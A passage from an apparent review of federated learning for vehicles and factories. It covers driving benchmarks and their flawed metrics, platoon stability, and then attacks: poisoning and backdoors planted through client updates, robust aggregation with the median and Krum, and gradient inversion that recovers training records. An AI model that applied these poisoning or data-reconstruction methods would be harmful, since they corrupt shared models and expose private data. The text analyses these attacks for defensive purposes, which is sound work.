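| Best single-town model | 50.01 | 18.79% | 69.52% | 0.71 |
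| Centralised | 63.30 | 29.24% | 80.08% | 0.78 |

FedAvg failed after one round for much the same reason that averaging two good reactor controllers produced a bad one. The clients had trained separately for a long time, so their parameters were no longer compatible when averaged. In later rounds the clients started from a shared model, and by the fifth round FedAvg was 8.5 points ahead of the best single-town model and less than 5 points behind centralised training. The first-round result was therefore a poor guide to whether FedAvg could train a driving model.

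The gap of almost 49 points between the two methods after one round overstates the benefit of FedE2E's three steps, because FedE2E trained its student on the server's labelled data after collecting the clients' models, while FedAvg only averaged them. FedDF, an older distillation method that used the same server data, is a fairer comparison. It scored 51.78, about 4 points below FedE2E. Most of that difference seems to come from alignment, since FedE2E's score fell to 50.80 without that step.

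After five rounds, FedE2E led FedAvg by only 1.8 points. Each figure is an average of three runs, and FedAvg's runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the lead could partly be chance. The later rounds of FedE2E were ordinary FedAvg, starting from the model FedE2E had produced. If clients can take part in several rounds, FedAvg alone may be good enough.

None of these models drives safely. Even the centralised model failed on about 156 of the 220 routes. It succeeded in 33% of the emergency-braking situations, compared with 28% for FedE2E after one round. Much of the problem comes from the network design rather than the training method. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a score of 59.53 for the same design, close to Lian and López's results. A newer design scored 77.90 and succeeded on 55% of the routes.

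The 220 routes also total only about 73 minutes of driving, whereas the failure-rate calculation for braking required hundreds of millions of hours. *LaWanle* notes that CARLA's game-like images and small number of scripted scenes let models adapt to the simulator.

### Scores that reward standing still

The one-round FedAvg model drove worst but had the best infraction score in the table, 0.93. It covered only 8.45% of the average route, so it had few chances to break a rule or hit anything. A car that never moved would get the maximum score of 1. Another federated method, FedRDN, had the best result for traffic signs, at 30.35%, but did not drive any route successfully.

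Bench2Drive's comfort score has a similar flaw. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it mostly measures how long a car stands still. Across eight models, the score and the time spent standing still had a correlation of 0.97. Lian and López avoid this problem by leaving comfort out.

Even the driving score can make a poor model look good. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a simulated car that made no use of its cameras, drove at a constant 18 km/h and steered towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.57 on a ten-route subset, close to the best single-town model's 50.01, although the scores are not directly comparable because the second covers all 220 routes.

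They also found that a closed-loop test may not be fully closed, because Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces the steering of models that plan a path with its own. When they disabled this override, one well-known model's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76. The flaw should not affect FedE2E, whose models steer directly, but it makes comparisons with other models on the benchmark less reliable.

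### A jointly trained speed controller

Federated learning can also train a small part of a conventional controller instead of a network that does all the driving. Zeng, Semiari and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on the Road*, did this for a controller that keeps a car at a target speed. With $e(t)$ as the difference between the target and actual speed, the controller sets the acceleration to

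$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \sum_{j \le t} e(j)\,\Delta t + K_d\, \frac{e(t)-e(t-1)}{\Delta t}.$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that have built up, and the last to how fast the error is changing. A small neural network adjusts the three gains, $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. The cars train this network on their own trips and send its parameters to a mobile base station, which averages those that arrive in time.

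The simulated cars had to follow speeds recorded on real trips in Columbus, Ohio. The table compares the federated controller's mean squared speed error with that of model predictive control, a method also used in chemical plants.

| Traffic | Federated controller | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh braking before an accident | 0.0993 | 0.4231 |
| Stop-and-go traffic | 0.0114 | 0.2751 |
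| Changing speed limits in roadworks | 0.0032 | 0.0561 |

The comparison favours the federated controller, which acted every second while the other controller acted every two seconds. Even one second is a long time between decisions at driving speed.

Zeng and colleagues also tested controllers trained on one car's data. One was off by as much as 1.42 metres per second, nearly three times a common design limit of 0.5. But this controller had learned only from smooth acceleration, so the result is weak evidence of how a controller would perform if its car had more varied data. The paper has no comparison with centralised training.

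Over whole trips, the federated controller's distance error was below about 40 metres in 90% of cases, half the local controller's error. That hardly matters for arriving on time, but it could exceed the gap to the car in front. The test was closed-loop for the car's own speed, because each acceleration changed the next error. But the target speeds came from recordings, so a car that braked late received the same targets as one that braked on time.

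The method assumes that all the cars respond to the controller in the same way and forces them to use identical parameters. A loaded van takes longer to stop than an empty one, so the two may need different gains. Zeng and colleagues also present fast training as a way for cars to adapt to traffic. Training takes 20 rounds of 0.02 seconds each, or 0.4 seconds in total, although the paper gives 0.2. A car that installed the result immediately would be using an untested controller.

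### Cars that drive as a group

The cars in Zeng and colleagues' work learn from one another but then drive separately. Cooperative driving also requires moving vehicles to exchange messages, which have much tighter deadlines than model updates. If a car misses a message that the car in front is braking, it has to react within a fraction of a second using only its own sensors.

In a platoon, vehicles follow one another closely and transmit how hard they are accelerating or braking to each other. The group is safe only if small errors shrink as they pass from one vehicle to the next, a property called string stability. Li, Darbha and Zhou (2026), in *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons*, say that the safety benefits of platooning depend on it. A spacing error of one metre shrinks to 43 centimetres by the eighth follower if every follower multiplies it by 0.9, but grows to 2.1 metres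 if every follower multiplies it by 1.1.

*AVDDPG* (Boin, Lei and Yang, 2022) applied federated learning to simulated platoons of three, four and five vehicles. Each vehicle learned by trial and error how hard to accelerate or brake, based on how far its gap to the vehicle ahead was from the target, the difference in their speeds, and both vehicles' acceleration. The researchers tried combining models either across platoons, between vehicles in the same position, or within a platoon, where each follower's model also drew on that of the vehicle ahead.

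Combining models within the platoon worked best and clearly outperformed training without federation at all three platoon lengths. However, the training reward covered only each vehicle's own position, speed and smoothness. It did not measure how much an error grows along the platoon, so a better reward does not show that the platoon is string stable.

Some research on federated platooning is even further from driving. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vehicular Platooning with Wireless Federated Learning*, made the lead vehicle the server and the followers its clients. Their method improved a measure of model-update freshness by up to 45%. But the learning task used pictures of Martian terrain from NASA's rovers, so success at it doesn't indicate whether a lorry would keep a safe distance.

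*Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports a test with a physical platoon of four vehicles, though without federated learning. Each follower reacted to the two vehicles ahead. The researchers chose settings that limited its response to a disturbance from either vehicle to half the disturbance's size, so the two responses together could not make the disturbance grow. Researchers could check a federated controller the same way before running it on a real vehicle.

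### Sharing what the cars see

Cars can also use cooperative perception, sharing what they detect so that one car learns about a pedestrian hidden from it by a parked van. Federated learning could train the models, but the cars would still have to exchange information while driving. In 2023, *Collaborative Perception in Autonomous Driving* found that federated methods for connected cars focused on what each car perceives by itself, and called for work on combining federated learning with cooperative perception.

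A later experiment comes closer, although its cars communicate with a roadside server rather than with each other. In *FLAD*, Xiang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) divided data from CARLA among 50 virtual vehicles, which jointly trained a network to turn camera images and laser scans into features. While driving, each car sends its features to a language model on the roadside server, which returns a path to follow.

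After federated training, the accuracy of traffic light recognition rose from 79.9% to 92.66%, and driving scores in closed-loop tests rose by 16%. The network had already been trained centrally, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than from federation. The best driving score was about 30, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Covering 30.8% of the route with an infraction figure of 0.38 would normally give a score of about 12.

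Even after training, the cars would need the roadside server for every new path. If the connection failed in the middle of a junction, a car would need a way to continue or stop safely by itself.

*Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* (2026) warns that the features cars share while driving can be enough to reconstruct the original camera images. Keeping recordings in the car during training does not prevent this.

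### When every car makes the same mistake

If all the cars on a road run the same global model, they may all make the same mistake at the same moment. An unusual reflection could make a whole line of cars brake, or every car approaching a junction could miss the same cyclist. In a platoon, a shared fault can make an error grow from car to car. If all eight followers use a controller that enlarges errors by 10%, the error more than doubles, as in the example above. If four of them used a different controller that reduced errors by 10%, the error would shrink slightly.

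A shared model makes mistakes more likely to happen together, though it does not make them more frequent on average. A centrally trained model carries the same risk when a single carmaker uses one model for its whole fleet.

The reply is weaker when competing companies form a federation, because without it they would have had different models. Suppose two cars of different makes watch the same pedestrian and warn each other. If each car misses the pedestrian with probability $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $c$, the probability that both miss is

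$$p^2 + c\,p(1-p).$$

The figures below are invented, but they show what the companies would have to weigh up.

| Models | Each car misses | Correlation | Both cars miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, with unrelated errors | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Separate, with slightly related errors | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| One joint model, twice as good | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | About 1 in 4,000 |

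Each car is safer with the joint model, but the two cars are more than twice as likely to both miss the pedestrian as they are with separate models whose errors are slightly related. The joint model is better for cars that do not exchange warnings. The concern is greatest where one car is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

Separate models would not be fully independent, since companies may use similar data and starting networks. All of Lian and López's clients began with the same network, already trained on a public collection of everyday images. Separate models can also be much worse, as the four single-town models were, scoring between 29.84 and 50.01. A single shared controller is also easier to test in a platoon, because three different controllers could be arranged in 243 ways across five vehicles.

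Before they decide, companies could measure the correlation by running their separate models and the joint one on the same scenes and counting how often two cars fail together. They would need results for each scene, because averages don't show which failures coincide. Lian and López's results show that the single-town models had different weaknesses. The model trained on Town03 succeeded in 63% of the situations that tested giving way but only 10% of those that tested overtaking, compared with 30% and 17% for the Town12 model. But the paper does not list which routes each model failed on, so readers cannot make this count themselves.

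## Poisoned updates and leaked data

Participants in a federation train on data that nobody else can see, so a dishonest participant, or a hacker who has taken over a participant's computer, can send an update designed to damage the shared model. Researchers call this poisoning. Even honest updates can reveal data that a participant wanted to keep private. The remedies for these two problems conflict, because the server has to examine each update to catch a poisoned one, but it may work out a participant's data from the updates it examines.

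### Untargeted attacks and backdoors

An untargeted attack makes the whole model worse. A poisoned fault detector might miss faults of every kind, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. A backdoor makes the model fail only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a road-sign detector could recognise every sign correctly except stop signs with a certain sticker. It would pass the carmaker's tests because none of the test images would show the sticker.

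*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways to poison a model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. Some recent attacks adjust the update until it looks ordinary enough to pass common checks.

### A re-test under realistic conditions

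In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that research on poisoning has often given attackers unrealistic advantages. Some studies assume that malicious clients take part in every round, make up 20% to 50% of the federation, or can see the honest clients' updates.

One of their examples concerns a federation of 100 clients from which the server draws 10 at random for each round. The attacker wants a 99% chance that at least four of the ten are malicious. If the attacker controls $m$ clients, the chance is

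$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{100-m}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}.$$

The smallest $m$ that reaches 99% is 69. The paper gives 71, which would be right if the server could draw the same client twice in one round. With either figure, the attacker must control about 70% of the clients. With ten malicious clients, only about one round in 120 would include at least four of them, and a third of rounds would include none.

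Chen and colleagues also calculate that the server has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a particular client five rounds in a row. This overstates the difficulty for an attacker who controls several clients, because the server could pick any of them in each round. If the attacker controls ten clients, the chance that the server picks at least one of them in every one of the five rounds is about 13%.

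The researchers used the same 100 clients in their experiments, and between 1% and 10% of them were malicious. They tried up to six backdoor attacks on each of six public datasets, which contained photographs, handwritten characters, film reviews, news articles, shopping records and hospital records. The server used FedAvg with no defences, and training lasted 500 or 2,000 rounds. The clients generally had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections in the ideal setting, while all three varied in the practical setting.

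Earlier studies often reported how well a backdoor worked after the last round. Chen and colleagues averaged its success over the last 10% of rounds. They also measured how much that success fluctuated and how accurate the model remained on ordinary inputs.

In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. In the practical setting, results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On the hospital records, one attack remained effective while three others did much worse. On the shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at a certain share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Adding more malicious clients did not always help the attacker.

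Backdoor attacks remained a threat, however. Several still worked well on the photographs, film reviews and news articles, and the strongest ones on the two text datasets had little effect on accuracy for ordinary inputs.

The study omits its results for untargeted attacks and presents most of the others only as graphs. The two settings also differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much protection comes from drawing clients at random. None of the datasets came from a factory or a vehicle.

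### Why a few factories are more exposed

Federations of factories usually don't draw clients at random for each round. If five plants of equal weight take part in every round, one compromised plant supplies a fifth of every averaged update. In Chen and colleagues' federation, a single malicious client supplies a tenth of the average in about one round out of ten, or 1% overall. The compromised plant therefore has 20 times as much influence, and it can attack in any number of consecutive rounds. The study's limit of 10% malicious clients also cannot apply, because one plant out of five is 20%.

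FedAvg can make poisoning worse because it weights each client's update by a sample count that the client reports itself. A plant that overstates its count gets more than a fifth of the weight, unless the partners agree on fixed weights in advance. Under NVIDIA's cyclic method, a compromised client that trains last can replace the global model.

Factories have some advantages because the partners know each other, can sign contracts and can inspect each other's security. But a hacker needs to break into only the least protected partner.

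A large fleet of cars is closer to the federation that Chen and colleagues tested. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, 1% would be 1,000 cars, and breaking into them one by one would be expensive. But cars of the same model run the same software, so one flaw could let an attacker into many of them at once. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage this risk, among others.

### The median and Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that averaging updates cannot tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary values. Suppose five plants send the following changes to a single parameter.

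| Plant | Change | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| D | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| E (compromised) | −10 | 235 |

The four honest plants average 1.0, but including Plant E brings the average to −1.2, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction. The median, or middle value, of all five is 0.9, so using the median for each parameter would largely remove Plant E's influence.

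Krum, the rule that the 2017 paper proposes, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. If the server expects at most $f$ bad clients out of $n$, it gives client $k$ the score

$$s_k=\sum_{j\in N_k}\lVert u_k-u_j\rVert^2,$$

where $u_k$ is the client's update and $N_k$ contains the $n-f-2$ other clients whose updates are closest to it. The server then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. In the example, $n$ is 5 and $f$ is 1, so each score covers the two nearest neighbours, and Krum selects Plant B.

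Krum's guarantee requires $n \ge 2f+3$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of bad ones, so a federation needs at least five clients to tolerate one bad client and seven to tolerate two. The federations of Siemens' two factories, NVIDIA's two data centres and the three chemical plants are all too small. With two clients, the median is the same as the mean, so it gives no protection. With three or more, a single bad client cannot push the median outside the range of the honest values.

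Both rules can also discard useful information. Krum would reject Plant D's update even if the plant were honest and its update differed only because it makes a different product. This is a serious drawback when the partners joined the federation to learn from each other's differences.

### Poisoning a model of aircraft engines

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on NASA's simulated records of engines that run until they fail. Four clients, each with 50 engines, stood in for airlines and took part in every round. Two had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types. The shared model predicted how many more flights an engine could make and flagged engines close to failure.

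The table shows the root mean square error in flights, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | FedAvg | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| One client swaps its fault labels | 28.7 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| One client reverses and enlarges its update | 84.0 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Two clients reverse and enlarge their updates | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| One client plants a backdoor | 16.9 | 17.4 | 19.6 |

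The backdoor is the most worrying result because it barely changes the error, so an airline that checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed it. It trained the model to treat an engine as healthy whenever one sensor showed an unusual reading. Under FedAvg, the model treated 94.9% of the test records from engines close to failure as healthy once the researchers added that reading. Aggregating updates with the median instead reduced this to 49.8%, and Krum reduced it to 6.4%.

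With no attack, Krum's error was 18.7, worse than the 17.9 that the airlines averaged by training alone, so using it cancelled the benefit of joining the federated training. Its results also varied widely. In the tests with one untargeted attacker, the error was around 19 in four of the five runs but about 41 in the other, where Krum had selected an honest client with a poor model.

Four clients is also one fewer than the minimum for Krum's guarantee to hold. With six clients, the backdoor's success rate fell to 45.8% under FedAvg and 3.4% under Krum, partly because the attacker was a smaller share of the clients. On a harder dataset with four clients, the success rate rose to 99.9% under FedAvg and 16.1% under Krum.

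Mitra and colleagues also tested a form of personalised federated learning in which each airline kept its own final layers. This alone gave no protection, because the poison entered through the shared layers. Combining it with Krum reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8%. The result matters for companies such as Siemens that plan to share only some parameters.

The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence. Mitra and colleagues expect Krum would probably fail against attackers who did, and they have not checked whether the trigger would be realistic on a working engine.

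Poisoning can also cause crashes in simulated driving. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that under one attack, the no-collision rate fell to 10.24% with an existing defence, while the paper's own method kept it at 100%. Designs without a server have the added weakness that no central computer can compare all the updates. In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), the effects of false labels spread from each poisoned node to its neighbours and beyond. Average accuracy eventually fell to 53%, about as good as guessing, but this required poisoning 70 of the best-performing nodes.

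### Faulty sensors can do the same damage

A plant can poison a model by accident. If a thermometer drifts upwards by five degrees, the plant trains on false readings and sends the resulting update. *Federated Learning for Efficient Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that FedAvg treats all clients as equally reliable and cannot allow for a deteriorating sensor. The paper proposes giving more weight to clients whose sensors and detection results have been consistent.

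Several studies have simulated such faults. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025) added random noise to some airlines' engine data and proposed four ways of combining models to limit the damage. *Beyond Easy Clients* replaced one client's actions with random ones to simulate a robot with a failed drive motor. The best method, which weights clients by their task difficulty and improvement, still reached a success rate of 75.6%.

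The server may be unable to tell a fault from an attack. In *Agentic Trust Coordination for Federated Learning through Adaptive Thresholding*, Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues (2026) note that sensor noise, changing data and poor connections can produce the same unusual updates as an attacker. They propose, but have not yet tested, a controller that monitors each client over several rounds, excludes it if the problem persists and readmits it once it recovers.

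Temporary exclusion works better for a broken sensor, which the plant can repair, than for an attacker, who can behave well until readmitted. The plant can best find a fault because it can compare the sensor with a second instrument before training.

### How an update can reveal data

In some networks, a single division is enough to recover a training record. Take a neuron in the first layer that multiplies each input by a weight and then adds a number called the bias. If one record $x$ activates the neuron, the training error changes with the weights at a rate of $c\,x$ and with the bias at a rate of $c$, where $c$ depends on the rest of the network. A server that receives both can calculate

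$$\frac{c\,x}{c}=x.$$

Suppose the record is a temperature of 80 °C and a pressure of 5 bar, and $c$ is 0.02. The server receives 1.6 and 0.1 for the weights and 0.02 for the bias. Dividing 1.6 and 0.1 by 0.02 gives the original readings, 80 and 5.

Clients normally train on batches of many records, which mixes the records' contributions. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found a way to separate them. The server looks for neurons that only one record activated, recovers those records and subtracts their contributions. This leaves other neurons with only one unknown record, so the server can repeat the process.

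The table shows the share of records that a server recovered without tampering with the model.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Phone motion-sensor records | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

A dishonest server that altered the model and had similar data of its own recovered every motion-sensor record even from batches of 512.

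Unusual records were the easiest to recover. In a factory, these could be records of a fault or a new product, which are often the ones a company most wants to protect.

The method works only if the network begins with a layer in which every neuron receives every input and the client sends the result of a single training step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg, in which clients take many steps before sending an update, to future work.

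Tests on realistic image models are more reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct images from the updates of three object detectors. They used a general method that starts with random noise and adjusts it to produce the same update. They made the task easier by using one image at a time and giving the attacker the correct labels.

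The attack failed on all three detectors in normal training. It produced faint shapes from one, a small version of YOLOv8, only when the researchers fixed some of the network's internal statistics. Developers do not normally do this when training that model. Only one of five modern image classifiers yielded a partly recognisable picture.

These tests assumed that the server follows the rules and has no model of what the client's images typically look like. Most of the researchers work at Scaleout, a federated learning company and partner in the Swedish DREAM project, so they have an interest in showing that the risk is small. But they improved on earlier attacks before concluding that the detectors could resist them.

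Together, the two studies suggest that a car's camera detector is fairly safe from a server that follows the training protocol but tries to infer private data from the updates. A plant operator who trains a simple network on sensor readings has more reason to worry. Valadi and colleagues did not test such data and say their conclusions may not apply to it.

Even an uncertain risk of leaking data can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the risks properly.

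### Differential privacy and its costs

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record. The client restricts how far each record can change the update, then adds random noise, as Siemens' circuit board system does to its parameters. A training procedure $M$ satisfies the standard definition if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

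$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data. Ignoring $\delta$, seeing the result can raise that estimate to at most 73% if $\varepsilon$ is 1, but to as much as 99.97% if $\varepsilon$ is 8. A claim that a system uses differential privacy therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

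The noise reduces accuracy more in small federations. If each of $n$ clients adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. That is $0.01\sigma$ for 10,000 phones and about $0.45\sigma$ for five plants, roughly 45 times as much.

A plant with many records can add less noise to its update, because each record has little effect on it. But this noise protects individual records, not facts common to all of them. If every batch reveals a company's reactor operating temperature, hiding any one batch does not keep the temperature secret. To protect the plant as a whole, the noise would have to mask its entire contribution, which could leave little for the others to learn from in a federation of five plants.

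The noise does not stop poisoning either. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested attacks on three systems in which clients add noise before sending their updates. The attacks either kept the models from converging or greatly reduced their accuracy, and adapted versions also evaded defences that filter out unusual updates.

### Secure aggregation and its costs

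Secure aggregation hides each update without making the total less accurate. In a common method, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

| Plant | True update | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +3 (with B), +10 (with C) | 13.5 |
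| B | 0.7 | −3 (with A), +4 (with C) | 1.7 |
| C | 0.9 | −10 (with A), −4 (with B) | −13.1 |
| Total | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |

Real systems draw the secret numbers from such a large range that the masked values reveal nothing by themselves.

Coordination grows quickly with the number of clients. Five plants form 10 pairs, while 1,000 cars form almost 500,000, so large systems need ways to avoid connecting every pair. If a car loses its connection after agreeing on its secret numbers, those numbers no longer cancel, and the remaining cars have to help the server remove them. Encryption methods such as Paillier don't use these secret numbers but can make messages much larger, as in the gas pipeline detector.

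Even with secure aggregation, partners in a small federation can work out someone's update by subtracting their own from the total. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone also does not stop an attacker from working out whether a particular record was in the training data, so developers usually combine it with differential privacy.

### Checking updates that the server cannot see

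In the table above, the server could not detect it if Plant C had sent −10 instead of 0.9, because it would receive only a different total. The median and Krum both need the individual updates, so they cannot be used with a simple form of secure aggregation.

Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms. Seven have secure aggregation, three have Krum or a similar rule, and only IBM's and Flower have both. The list does not show whether the two protections work together.

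One solution is to compare the updates while they remain hidden. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) proposes a form of secure aggregation with a Krum-type rule built in. Like Krum, it needs at least five clients to tolerate one bad one. Another option is to inspect the updates inside protected hardware that the server's operator cannot look into, but the clients then have to trust the hardware's maker.

Adding noise for privacy makes the comparison less reliable. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives a condition for Krum's guarantee, which for five clients with one bad one works out as

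$$18\;\mathbb{E}\lVert G-\mathbb{E}G\rVert^2<\lVert\mathbb{E}G\rVert^2.$$

$G$ is an honest client's update after one training step, and $\mathbb{E}G$ is its average value. The condition therefore requires honest updates to vary little compared with their length. Noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on each of $d$ parameters adds $18d\sigma^2$ to the left-hand side. For a network with 30,018 parameters, the size of Mitra and colleagues' engine model, the noise alone breaks the condition once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.14% of the length of the average update. Krum may still work beyond that point, but without a guarantee.

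A large fleet could divide its cars into groups, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the group averages. Larger groups give each car more privacy but weaken the protection against poisoning. If 1% of the cars are malicious and spread at random, almost every group of 1,000 contains at least one, so the median has few clean averages to draw on. With groups of ten, about 90% are clean, but each car's update is hidden among only nine others. Five plants are too few to divide this way, so they would have to choose between showing their updates to someone they all trust and accepting that a poisoned one could go unnoticed.
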